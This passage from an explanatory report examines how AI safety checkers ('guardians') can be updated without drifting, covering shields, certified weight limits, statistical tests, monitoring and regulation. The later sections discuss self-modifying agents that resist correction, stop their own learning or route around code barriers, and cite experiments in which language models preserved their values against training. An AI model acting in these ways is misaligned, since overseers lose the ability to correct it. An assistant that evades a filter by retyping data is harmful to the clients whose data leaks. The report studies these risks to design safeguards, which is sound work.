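They then compared several filtering policies on runs held back for testing. The strictest policy leaked nothing but removed all permitted content from the final outputs, an extreme case of what one-way learning could lead to. The best policy kept all permitted content and leaked forbidden information in 1.7% of runs. The rules stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test whether governance would stop a harmful rule change.

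### Signed patches to a safety checker

Malomgré and Simoens describe more fully how a change would be adopted. In their architecture, a "Safety Oracle" scores each proposed action and estimates its own uncertainty, and a separate enforcement layer applies a written risk policy to the results. Together, the two serve as the guardian. Other agents or people search for mistakes, confirm them, prepare corrections and release them in signed batches.

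Each batch lists the version it modifies, the confirmed mistakes that prompted it and its test results. The software may install a batch only if its signature is valid, the required test results are present and it fits the permitted sequence of versions. An old version's signature stays valid, so without the sequence check an attacker could reinstall a version with known weaknesses. New batches go to a few installations before the rest. If performance drops, the release manager can restore an earlier permitted version.

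People have more control when the risk is higher. In high-risk settings, they sign every batch. In medium-risk settings, they approve batches from summaries. In low-risk settings, they review only anomalies and periodic reports, so the system can in effect adopt its own changes. The document-sharing firm would need the high-risk arrangement, at least for patches that add approvals.

A second demonstration used 15 invented cases from a patient-messaging service. The system at first approved six draft replies and referred nine to people, but after two batches of patches it approved nine and blocked six, which matched the intended answers. Patches in this architecture can therefore loosen a standard as well as tighten it. Malomgré and Simoens used the same 15 cases throughout and did not test whether the process would reject a harmful patch. They claim only that the architecture works as software,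 not that it is safe for real use. A signature can prove who approved a patch and that nobody altered it afterwards, but the patch may still be wrong.

### Change plans in US medical-device law

Regulators of medical devices already use change specifications. When Feng and colleagues ran their simulations, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was considering a proposal that has since become law. The law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

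The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts:

- The Description of Modifications lists the planned changes.
- The Modification Protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, including the results it must achieve.
- The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

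According to FDA slides, the Impact Assessment covers the effects of each change separately and of all the changes together. A guardian's specification should do the same.

The previous edition of the guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribed in *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), explicitly included updates that software makes automatically. It also protected against bio-creep. Manufacturers can bring some new devices to market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes.

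The FDA authorises the plan as a whole, and the manufacturer then decides whether each update complies with it. The firm might want to be stricter and require someone outside the engineering team to agree to every update that adds approvals.

These rules apply to a guardian only if it is part of a medical device, which it might be if it checked doses proposed by a clinical assistant. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper mentions changes to guardrails as one way such devices could evolve. The paper is open for comment until 19 October and sets no requirements.

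### Feedback loops and planned changes in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk and that continue to learn after they go on sale or into service. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. A guardian retrained on its own verdicts closely fits this description. But the article sets no numerical limit and doesn't require any particular share of human labels.

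Article 43 covers the conformity assessment, a check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. As with the FDA's plans, the provider can then make the change without a new review. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, however, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the planned changes.

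Neither article applies automatically to guardians. The high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products, and listed uses in areas such as hiring, credit, policing and critical infrastructure. A guardian that blocks dangerous commands at a waterworks might qualify as a safety component, although the Act's recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. A guardian that reviews an AI system's decisions about job applicants could fall under the rules for hiring. The document-sharing firm's guardian and the reviewers in Codex and Claude Code would not normally count as high-risk.

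Providers don't have to comply with either provision yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For now, most firms that write a change specification will be doing so voluntarily.

### A one-page specification for the document-sharing firm

The firm could combine a fixed check, one-way learning and proposed changes in a single page.

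| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Constraint | No client's personal data leaves the firm without the client's recorded consent. |
| Meaning | Personal data is any information about a client whom the recipient could identify, including information that is already public. The attached worked cases show how the rule applies. The privacy officer decides doubtful cases and adds them to the collection. |
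| Outside the guardian's control | The guardian cannot edit the constraint, its meaning, the worked cases, the consent register, the mail system's consent check, the tests, the saved original guardian or this page. It may propose changes to the privacy officer. |
| Learned refusals | The guardian may add refusals at any time. They run as a separate check after its verdict, so they can block an email but never release one. Each expires after three months unless a reviewer examines the cases and confirms it. |
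| Weights, memory, threshold and written policy | These change only as one numbered version, at most once a quarter. Engineers train new versions only on labels from reviewers who did not see the guardian's verdicts. |
| Evidence | Tests on fresh cases must show that the new version approves no more than 12% of forbidden requests for any kind of file, and refuses no more legitimate requests than the current version. Reviewers also examine every request from the past month that the new version approves and the original guardian rejects. A new kind of false approval rules the version out. |
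| Agreement | The head of engineering signs every version. The privacy officer must also sign if the new version approves any test case or past request that the current one rejects. |
| Rollback | Either signatory can restore the previous version alone. Engineers exclude the withdrawn version's verdicts from training, and reviewers recheck the emails that it approved and the restored version rejects. |
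| Changes to this page | Both signatories must agree, after seeing a list of past cases whose right answers would change. |

Learned refusals can take effect without a new test because they run separately. If the firm added them to the guardian's memory instead, they could affect its other verdicts and turn some correct rejections into approvals.

### When the words stay the same but the meaning moves

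A guardian can drift from a rule that nobody has edited. Suppose the firm's specification contained the constraint but not the definition of personal data. After learning from hurried reviewers' corrections, the guardian might approve a list of clients' addresses from a public register, explaining that public information is not personal data.

An audit of the written policy would find nothing wrong, because the text is unchanged, its hash matches and every signature is valid. Li and colleagues warn that rules in natural language can be reinterpreted to justify an action after the fact. Their executable tests could keep part of a rule's meaning fixed, for instance by blocking any file with a column of addresses. But a test that relies on a language model to judge whether a file contains personal data is as open to interpretation as the rule.

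Other files allow similar shifts.

| File | What the firm meant | Another reading of the same words |
|---|---|---|
| Fees by town, with only one client in each town | Personal data, because the town identifies the client | Anonymous statistics |
| A client's work email address | Personal data | A company's contact details |
| Records with account numbers instead of names | Personal data if the recipient can match the numbers to clients | Anonymous records |

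The definition in the one-page specification settles the question of public addresses, but it relies on whether the recipient "could identify" the client, which for the fees depends on what the recipient knows about each town. The rest of the constraint is open to interpretation too. It is unclear whether consent to share files with "advisers" covers a new auditor, or whether a file in a shared folder has left the firm.

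Worked cases leave less room for interpretation because each one records the right answer for a particular file. If a new version of the guardian approves the list of public addresses, it fails that case, however convincing its explanation. The cases give little guidance on files unlike them, so the collection has to grow as new questions arise. Each entry should include a date and a reason.

The firm can also look for reinterpretation by comparing the old and new versions' explanations when their verdicts differ. If the new version relies on a distinction that isn't in the specification, such as between public and private addresses, it has in effect added an exception. The firm can then send that exception to the privacy officer as a proposed rule change.

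## What can be proved about a guardian that keeps changing?

A proof about a guardian needs an exactly stated property, and it applies only while its assumptions hold. The table lists four kinds of guarantee, from strongest to weakest. All of them come from outside the guardian, unlike a proof a guardian might make about its own successor.

| Guarantee | What it establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
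| Fixed checker outside the guardian | No action breaks a formal rule, whatever the guardian learns | Every action passes through the checker, and the checker's records are right |
| Certified range of weights | Every update within the range keeps a stated property | The cases behind the certificate are representative and correctly labelled |
| Statistical test of an update | An update that exceeds an error limit has only a small chance of passing | The test cases are a random sample with correct labels |
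| Monitoring during use | A false alarm is unlikely, however often people look | Correctly labelled results keep arriving |

### A fixed checker outside the guardian

A shield is a separate program that lets a learning system's safe actions through and replaces or removes unsafe ones. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a formal rule and a simplified model of the system's surroundings. The shield does not depend on how the system learns, so updating the system cannot weaken the shield's guarantee. *Follow the STARs* (2025) also describes shields as treating the systems they supervise as black boxes.

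A shield also has to plan ahead. In one example, a controller learns to run a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at up to two litres a second when the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield therefore stops the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds could add six litres while none flows out. Alshiekh and colleagues find such limits by treating the problem as a game against the surroundings and working out which of its 602 states leave the controller a safe option whatever happens next.

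A guardian may need similar foresight. Suppose a nightly program at the document-sharing firm copies client files into a shared folder. Once an outsider has access to that folder, they can see files added later without another approval from the guardian, so the shield has to block the request for access.

Engineers use a similar arrangement, called runtime assurance, for physical machines. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, put guardrails around a neural network that controls which way a spacecraft points. They explain that formal proofs about neural networks still work only for small problems over short periods. The guardrails instead enforce hard limits during flight, while separate "watchdog" software monitors the network's internal activity for signs that its performance is about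 to decline.

### One rule that software can check and one that it cannot

The mail system's consent check can enforce an exact rule if the firm's records software attaches to every file a list of the clients whose data it contains:

release a file only if, for every client on its list, the consent register says "yes".

The proof is short. Every email passes through the mail system, which releases a file only after each lookup returns "yes", and no part of the lookup uses the guardian's verdict. But the proof assumes that files cannot leave by another route, such as a website upload, and that the lists and the register are correct. Similarly, Alshiekh and colleagues' guarantee holds only while the real surroundings behave as the simplified model allows.

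The firm's actual constraint also forbids text that reveals to the recipient who a client is. A journalist could probably identify "a client who won a large settlement after the March train crash", but a tax office abroad could not, so no program can determine from the file alone whether this text breaks the constraint.

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, encountered this problem with rules such as "be empathetic". Their system uses one model to check another's responses during small talk, autism therapy at home and efforts to calm conflicts in schools. They do not claim an absolute guarantee, because the checking model cannot assess the situation with certainty and social norms are hard to turn into criteria. They describe a general trade-off between covering many kinds of behaviour weakly and covering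 a few kinds strictly.

The firm can strictly enforce the rule about lists, but proving that the rule holds does not prove that the wider constraint does. Suppose the assistant learns that the mail system blocks files from the records software, and starts retyping clients' details into new documents. A new document has an empty list, so the check has nothing to look up and the document passes. Every email would satisfy the formal rule while leaks increased. The firm could block all files with empty lists, but that would also block brochures and price lists.

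A shield can also hide drift in the system behind it. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) argue in *SafeAdapt* that shielding may mask the loss of safe behaviour rather than prevent it. This can happen in Alshiekh and colleagues' design. When their shield replaces an unsafe action, the developers can either punish the learner for its original choice or give it the reward that the safe replacement earned. With the second option, the learner has no reason to avoid unsafe actions. Neither option guarantees that it will stop choosing them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

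The firm's guardian could go wrong in the same way. If it approves a forbidden file and the mail system then blocks that file, nothing leaks. If the log records only "approved, no complaint", the next guardian would learn from it to approve such files, and if the mail system then failed, they would all leak. The log should therefore record the guardian's verdict and the mail system's decision separately.

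### Keeping an update within certified limits

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) restricts how a model can change, whereas a shield leaves the guardian free to change in any way. The method calculates a range for each weight so that a stated property, such as a minimum accuracy on earlier cases, holds for every combination of weights within the ranges. Developers can then train on any data by any method, and if a training step takes a weight outside its range, the software moves it back to the nearest limit.

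A simple guardian might have only two weights. It adds 2 points if a file names a client who has not consented, subtracts 1 if the recipient is a regular contact, and rejects the request if the total is above zero. A forbidden file for a regular contact scores 1, so the guardian rejects it. If each weight may move by at most 0.4, the file's lowest possible score is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2, and the guardian still rejects it. If training on wrong approvals pushed the weights to 1.2 and 1.5, the score would be −0.3 and the guardian would approve the file. The software that enforces the limit would move the weights back to 1.6 and 1.4, so the guardian would continue to reject it.

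This protects a guardian that learns from its own verdicts, because the certified property holds even if every label in the new training data is wrong.

Real networks have many layers, so the software must carry the ranges through each layer to find the worst possible output for each case. *InTAct* (2025) says that formal guarantees against forgetting typically rely on this kind of interval arithmetic. The calculation never underestimates how far the output could move, but it overestimates more with every layer. In a deep network, the certificate may therefore allow the early layers hardly any movement.

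The experiments were small for this reason. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a whole network only for handwritten digits, and it had two small convolutional layers and one final layer. For a larger image classifier, ResNet18, they certified just the last part. Their experiment on hate speech is the closest to a guardian's work. They used unmodified language models from five companies to turn comments into lists of numbers, then trained and certified a single layer that classified those lists. When they updated this layer on new collections of comments, they could guarantee a useful minimum accuracy on the original collection, though this sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on the new one.

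The ranges can also leave too little room for learning. In one experiment, a network that had learned to recognise two digits had to learn two more without leaving its certified ranges, and its accuracy on the new digits was 20%. It averaged 73% when the researchers used a sample of the new digits in advance to decide which weights should stay free. A firm that knows what its next update is for, such as a new kind of contract, could collect such a sample, but it cannot do this for unforeseen requests.

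Anisimov and colleagues extend the method to agents that learn by trial and error on small grids, such as a frozen lake with holes in the ice. They list every square from which some move could lead into a hole, then certify ranges of weights within which the agent always chooses a safe move from those squares. Because the list is complete, the guarantee does not depend on a sample. Agents forgot how to stay safe when the researchers instead penalised changes to important weights. Hossain and colleagues' remedy for guard models is also a penalty, so training on new data could override it if the data favoured a change strongly enough. The firm cannot list every forbidden email, but it could try to certify the verdict on each of its worked cases.

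Freezing the weights responsible for safe behaviour would be simpler, but researchers cannot yet identify those weights reliably. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four methods meant to identify them in general language models. They could not reproduce the results of one method. They applied each of the other three to ten sets of harmful requests and compared the parts of the model that it selected. The ten selections would have matched completely if they did not depend on the requests, but in most cases the parts common to all ten made up only 28 to 72% of everything selected. The overlap was even smaller when the researchers excluded parts that also mattered for ordinary tasks. A firm that used one set of forbidden requests to choose which weights to freeze might therefore miss weights that protect against another kind.

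If the certified property is an average, the guardian can still drift within the certified ranges. Its false approvals of one kind of file, such as medical records, can rise while the average stays within the limit. Each important kind of file would need its own certificate. The certificates also cover only the guardian's weights, so they no longer apply if somebody adds a lesson to its memory.

### Accepting an update with a chosen confidence

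A certificate based on 2,000 cases does not by itself cover future requests. To extend it to them, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a safety margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. The firm can also use this margin without certifying any weights, simply to decide whether to accept a finished update. It accepts the update if

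observed false approval rate ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2*N*))

where δ is the highest rate the firm will tolerate, *N* is the number of forbidden test cases and β is a small probability that the firm chooses. An update whose true rate is above δ then has at most a probability β of passing. The limit δ stays the same from one update to the next, so the rule also prevents bio-creep.

The table uses the firm's limit of 12% and a β of 5%. Its last column gives the chance that a guardian with the original's false approval rate of 10% would pass.

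| Forbidden test cases | Margin | Most false approvals allowed | Chance that an unchanged guardian passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 points | Cannot pass | 0% |
| 2,000 | 2.7 points | 185 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 1,077 | Over 99% |

With 100 cases, the margin is larger than the limit, so even a guardian that rejected every forbidden request would fail. Hoeffding's inequality gives a wide margin because it works for any score with a fixed minimum and maximum. For yes-or-no results, the firm can calculate the probabilities exactly. It could then allow up to 215 false approvals in 2,000 cases, and an unchanged guardian would pass about 88% of the time.

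The 5% is the chance that a bad update passes, not the chance that an accepted update is bad. If training produced 100 updates with rates just above the limit, up to five would pass on average, and every accepted update would be bad. A guardian that learns from its own approvals could face this problem, since its labels could make most of its updates worse.

The guarantee also depends on how people choose and label the cases. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point out that the cases must be independent draws from the real distribution, so a firm cannot apply this rule to cases chosen because they looked interesting.

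Wrong labels can make the test accept a guardian that it should reject. Suppose the firm collects 2,000 requests that the original constraint forbids, including 200 lists of clients' publicly available addresses. Its reviewers have come to regard such lists as exempt, so they label only the other 1,800 as forbidden. A new guardian approves 150 of the 1,800 and all 200 lists. The firm measures a false approval rate of 8.3% and accepts the update, because the rule allows up to 9.1% for 1,800 cases. The true rate is 350 in 2,000, or 17.5%. Collecting more cases would not help if the reviewers labelled them in the same way.

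### Watching the guardian between updates

A guardian that passed its test can still start to fail in use, for example because a supplier replaces the underlying model or the assistant finds new ways to phrase forbidden requests. Ordinary tests are unsuitable for repeated checks because the risk of a false alarm accumulates. If the firm ran a separate test every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 93% chance of at least one within a year.

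Anytime-valid tests avoid this problem by treating evidence like a gambler's winnings. A gambler who starts with £1 and never gets better than fair odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long he plays. If the chance were higher, he could plan to stop at £20 and expect to finish with more than £1, which fair odds do not allow. This result is called Ville's inequality. To use it, the firm bets against its own claim that the guardian works properly. If the claim is true, the winnings will probably always stay below £20, so the firm can check them every day and raise an alarm only if they reach £20. ZayxShawn's test for updates uses the same principle.

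Suppose the firm plants 20 forbidden requests a week in the guardian's queue and claims that the guardian approves at most 12% of them. The firm starts with a score of 1, doubles it each time the guardian approves a planted request, and multiplies it by about 0.864 each time the guardian rejects one. If the false approval rate is exactly 12%, the expected multiplier is 0.12 × 2 + 0.88 × 0.864 ≈ 1, so the expected score stays at 1. If the rate rises to 24%, the score reaches 20 after about 60 planted requests on average.

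At 20 planted requests a week, this takes three weeks, during which the guardian would approve about 33 ordinary forbidden requests. The test limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the firm will notice a problem quickly, or at all. If the false approval rate rose to just 15%, this score would tend to fall, and the alarm might never sound even though the guardian had exceeded its limit. Smaller bets, which multiply the score by 1.25 after an approval and 0.966 after a rejection, would detect a 15% rate, but only after nearly 800 planted requests.

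### An alarm tested on a robot arm

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses such bets to monitor machines. A barrier certificate is a danger score that is never negative, is at least 1 everywhere outside a safe area and, on average, never rises from one step to the next. If the score starts at 0.05, the machine has at most a 5% chance of ever leaving the safe area. But a score learned from data may rise in situations the data did not cover, and the 5% limit is then no longer guaranteed. The monitor bets that the score will rise, adjusts the size of each bet to recent movements, and raises an alarm when its winnings are large enough.

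The researchers tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a learned model that follows written instructions. The arm had three tasks, such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate. They introduced six faults, including rotated commands and a constant force pushing the hand, and ran each combination of task and fault from ten starting positions, for a total of 180 faulty runs. When the alarm sounded, the arm stopped and locked its joints. They later used the recorded runs to correct the model's commands.

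| Outcome in 180 faulty runs | No stop | Stop at the alarm | Corrected commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm left the safe area | 83 | 19 | 1 |
| Arm completed the task | 12 | 10 | 101 |

The alarm made the arm much safer but no more useful. The arm finished most of its tasks only with the corrected commands. In some runs the arm left the safe area within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence.

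These results also come from a setting that favours early alarms. With that setting, Cao and colleagues' theorem allows false alarms in up to about 27% of runs where the certificate is valid, although they report none in the runs without faults. The standard setting limits false alarms to 10%, but with it the arm left the safe area in 40 of the faulty runs instead of 19.

The firm would face the same trade-off between early alarms and false ones. It would also have to decide how to handle restarts of the score after updates, because each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing one total allowance for false alarms among the restarts, which makes later alarms slower.

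The firm could also detect unexpected kinds of drift if it bet on reviewers' findings about real requests instead of planted ones. But the score would stay low if the reviewers had come to share the guardian's mistakes.

When the alarm sounds, the firm needs a fallback, like the robot's brakes. Having people review all 10,000 monthly requests would take nearly 1,700 hours at ten minutes each. Switching to the saved original guardian is more practical, because the firm already knows roughly how often it fails. But the original may do no better if the requests have changed rather than the guardian, so engineers should first run both versions on the planted requests that set off the alarm.

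## Would a guardian that judges its own updates protect its constraints?

In every arrangement so far, people or outside software decide whether an update takes effect. A guardian could also judge its own updates, and arguably it would judge them well. If its goal is to enforce the consent rule, it has reason to reject any change that would make it enforce the rule less.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro claimed that almost all self-improving systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives each outcome a numerical score for how desirable it is. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) argues that a change to a system's goals affects everything it does afterwards, and that the system rates that future by its current goals. An agent that loves books therefore has a strong reason to refuse the goal of burning them, because adopting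 it would make the agent work against its present goal from then on.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent's goal might refer to its own utility function, for example if it wanted the stored function to equal zero. If its utility function were very large, an agent might delete a part it never expected to need. It might also change its goals to deter others. For example, if an assistant kept resubmitting forbidden requests, a guardian could adopt a goal of punishing this by refusing all the assistant's requests for a day. That would block legitimate work, but the threat might stop the resubmissions.

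### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises the argument. In its model, the agent acts at each step and also chooses the policy (its rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that it will use at the next step. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1. The agent maximises the expected total, in which a score *n* steps ahead is multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The highest possible total is therefore 1/(1 − γ).

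They compared three kinds of agent, which evaluate the future differently.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy that the agent expects to make future choices | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Present or future, with the same result | It adopts a goal that anything satisfies |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | It damages itself by accident |
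| Realistic | The present one | The one it will have by then | It resists correction |

One example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a certain command, it can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent types the command because it will then have a perfect score whatever happens on the board. The ignorant agent predicts its future moves as if its present policy would still choose them, so the change seems to make no difference, and it has no reason to type the command or avoid it. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win after the change. It still scores the future by games won, so it doesn't type the command.

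Suppose the document-sharing firm had a guardian that planned ahead and scored 1 for every month without a leak. A hedonistic version would redefine success so that every month scored 1. An ignorant version might accept an update that approved everything, because it would expect to keep judging files as it does now. Only a realistic version would count the leaks the update would cause.

Everitt and colleagues prove step by step that a realistic agent stays safe. Suppose the current policy always picks the best action according to the original utility function. If it handed control to a policy that acted worse after some possible observation, the expected total utility would fall, because the agent gives every observation some probability. Keeping the original policy would have been better, which contradicts the assumption. The next policy must therefore be as good as the current one, and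 the same reasoning applies to each later policy. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, but no rewrite lowers the expected total utility.

The proof covers changes to the agent but not to the information it receives. If the guardian's score depended on the contents of the consent register, the guardian could raise its score by editing the register, and the theorem would not rule this out. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which actions modify it and what the modifications will do.

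### How small errors can grow

Everitt and colleagues' agent always chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when an agent chooses actions that are not quite the best, has slightly wrong goals, has slightly wrong beliefs about its surroundings, or discounts the future too heavily. For each flaw, they worked out how much value the agent could lose from a later step onwards, compared with what it could still have achieved. Only the first flaw, choosing imperfect actions, allows this loss to grow as the agent rewrites itself.

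The derivation is short. Suppose the agent's initial plan, including all the rewriting it leads to, is worse than the best plan by at most ε. Let δ be the expected loss from step *t* onwards, measured at step *t*. Viewed from the first step, discounting reduces that loss to γᵗ⁻¹δ. This is part of the plan's total loss, so it cannot exceed ε, and therefore

δ ≤ ε / γᵗ⁻¹

Because γ is below 1, this limit grows exponentially until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most that any agent can lose.

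Suppose the planning guardian has a discount factor of 0.9 a month, so its highest possible total is 10, and its initial plan is within 0.1 of the best.

| Months since the start | Greatest possible loss from then on, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 30 | 24% |
| 40 | 68% |
| 44 or more | 100% |

A guardian can come very close to these limits. Suppose it replaces itself every month, the first 44 versions work perfectly, and every later version approves everything. Viewed from the start, the loss from all the later versions is only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10 ≈ 0.097, so the plan still counts as nearly the best, even though the guardian earns no more points after 44 months. Heavier discounting allows total failure to begin sooner. With a discount factor of 0.8 and an initial error of the same relative size, it could begin after 21 months.

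The plan would be acceptable if the firm really cared that little about distant leaks, but it presumably cares as much about a leak in four years as about one today. Designers may discount the future only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and Tětek and colleagues warn that self-modification is a serious problem in that case.

Tětek and colleagues contrast this with an agent that cannot rewrite itself, which makes errors of the same size but never loses more than ε. This is because the fixed agent must choose nearly the best action in every situation, while the self-modifying agent must do so only at its first decision, and its later versions can be as bad as that decision allowed.

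The other three imperfections do not compound this way. An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong goals rejects every rewrite that would serve those goals less well, so later versions are no further from the right goals than the first. The same is true of wrong beliefs and excessive discounting. If the guardian's monthly scores were wrong by at most 0.01, it could lose at most 2% of the maximum, however often it rewrote itself.

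The limit can be high even though it is constant. If the guardian's beliefs about what will happen next were wrong by at most one percentage point a month, the limit would be about 17% of the maximum with a discount factor of 0.9, and over 99% with a discount factor of 0.99. Mistaken beliefs do more damage over a longer horizon because their effects accumulate.

Every practical system chooses imperfectly, and Tětek and colleagues show that an agent with several imperfections, including imperfect choice, can deteriorate exponentially. Knowing about its own errors might not help the agent, because its reasoning about them would be just as imperfect. These are worst cases, though, and they do not claim that every such agent will deteriorate. Their model also lets the agent make any change at any time and gives people no way to correct it. The document-sharing firm, by contrast, can limit what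 updates change and restore the original guardian.

### Why a guardian cannot simply prove its successor safe

A guardian could try to avoid such errors by accepting a successor only if there is a mathematical proof that it is safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the most straightforward design runs into a problem they called the Löbian obstacle.

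Suppose the firm's guardian approves a file only after proving in a formal system, *T*, that the file is allowed. Its proposed successor follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. The guardian cannot predict every file the successor will approve, so it has to reason about the successor's rule:

1. The successor will approve a file only if *T* proves that the file is allowed.
2. The guardian has to show that every file the successor approves really is allowed.
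3. It therefore needs to prove that whenever *T* proves a file is allowed, the file is allowed.
4. The guardian's own proofs are also in *T*, so *T* would have to vouch for itself.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, rules out the last step in general. For any statement *P*, a system like *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" only if it can already prove *P*. So the guardian could vouch for the successor's proof about a file only if *T* already proved that the file was allowed. The guardian would have to work through the files in advance, which defeats the purpose of having a faster successor.

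The case where *P* is "0 = 1" shows why. *T* can prove that 0 does not equal 1. If it could also prove "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could conclude that it never proves 0 = 1 and is therefore free of contradictions. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The successor may still be safe, but the guardian cannot prove it this way.

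A guardian could avoid the obstacle by giving each successor a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. But the proof system would then get weaker with every update. If the first guardian could trust a chain of 100 successively weaker systems, the last of its successors could not approve a replacement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found other technical methods of avoiding the obstacle, but they considered the underlying puzzles only partly solved.

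Another way is for the agent to reason with probabilities instead of certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to such agents. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport used this idea to prove that some agents that follow updateless decision theory never strictly prefer to modify themselves. This theory recommends the response an agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face.

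In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations in a single calculation. The theorem for this version assumes only that the agent's success depends on its outward behaviour, not on how it reaches its decisions. The agent can then get any result it could get by rewriting itself without doing so. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because no earlier decision has to trust a later one. A powerful agent would also have to work out some responses as situations arose.

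In the other version, the agent chooses each response separately, so its choices can be poorly coordinated. Suppose it must choose twice between a green button and a red one, and earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, although pressing green twice would pay more. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself. The second theorem therefore assumes that such coordination problems never arise, an assumption that Demski and colleagues themselves call "bold and unjustifiable".

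Demski and colleagues then tried narrower assumptions. One is that the agent expects to do at least as well by leaving a later choice open as by fixing it now. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* requires this to hold only approximately. Any error then adds to the final result without being multiplied, but it must shrink to zero as the agent learns, and nothing guarantees that it will. Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches, still far from giving practical advice.

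The firm can also avoid the obstacle by judging updates with a separate test that does not change with the guardian, rather than relying on the guardian's own judgement, as in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*.

### When the constraint itself needs to change

A guardian that protected its constraints perfectly would also protect any mistakes in them. Suppose the firm adopts the exception for auditors under contract, and 50 requests a month fall under it. A realistic guardian would predict that the proposed update would approve all 50. Each approval would be a leak under its present rule, so it would reject the update. It couldn't distinguish this update from one that had drifted into approving the same 50 requests unless it considered who had authorised the change, which has no weight under its present rule.

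Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if the designers specify the original utility function wrongly and later try to change it, a realistic agent will resist. They cite 2015 work by Soares and co-authors on corrigibility, the property of accepting correction. According to Demski and colleagues, a central part of corrigibility is that when a person sets out to modify an AI system, the system should have no wish to interfere, whether by preventing the change, encouraging it or manipulating the person. A guardian that sought changes to its rules would therefore also fail this test.

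A realistic agent may also stop its own learning. Everitt and colleagues note that if designers want the agent's utility function to change as it learns more about what people value, the agent has reason to modify itself so that it stops learning. A guardian meant to learn the definition of personal data from the privacy officer's decisions might keep its first, crude definition. If the firm also required it to explore by approving some reversible actions it would otherwise refuse, to find out which refusals were wrong, the guardian might remove that requirement because these trials lower its expected score.

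Denying the guardian access to its own code may not prevent it from changing itself. Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would treat such a barrier as a problem to solve, and that giving it an aversion to changing its code would not help, because it could build another program to do the forbidden work. His argument is about very capable systems and does not establish how capable a system must be to behave this way. In some experiments, however, language models have acted to preserve their current values when they had information that training would change those values.

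Corrigibility therefore limits how firmly a guardian should hold to a fixed constraint. The firm wants the guardian to keep the rule despite pressure from employees and the assistant, and despite its own biased labels, but to give it up when the privacy officer changes it. In 2020, Tětek and colleagues considered this problem far from solved and saw their results as a reason to work on it. The firm's change specification deals with the problem outside the guardian, by letting only people change the rules.

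### Which results apply to a trained classifier?

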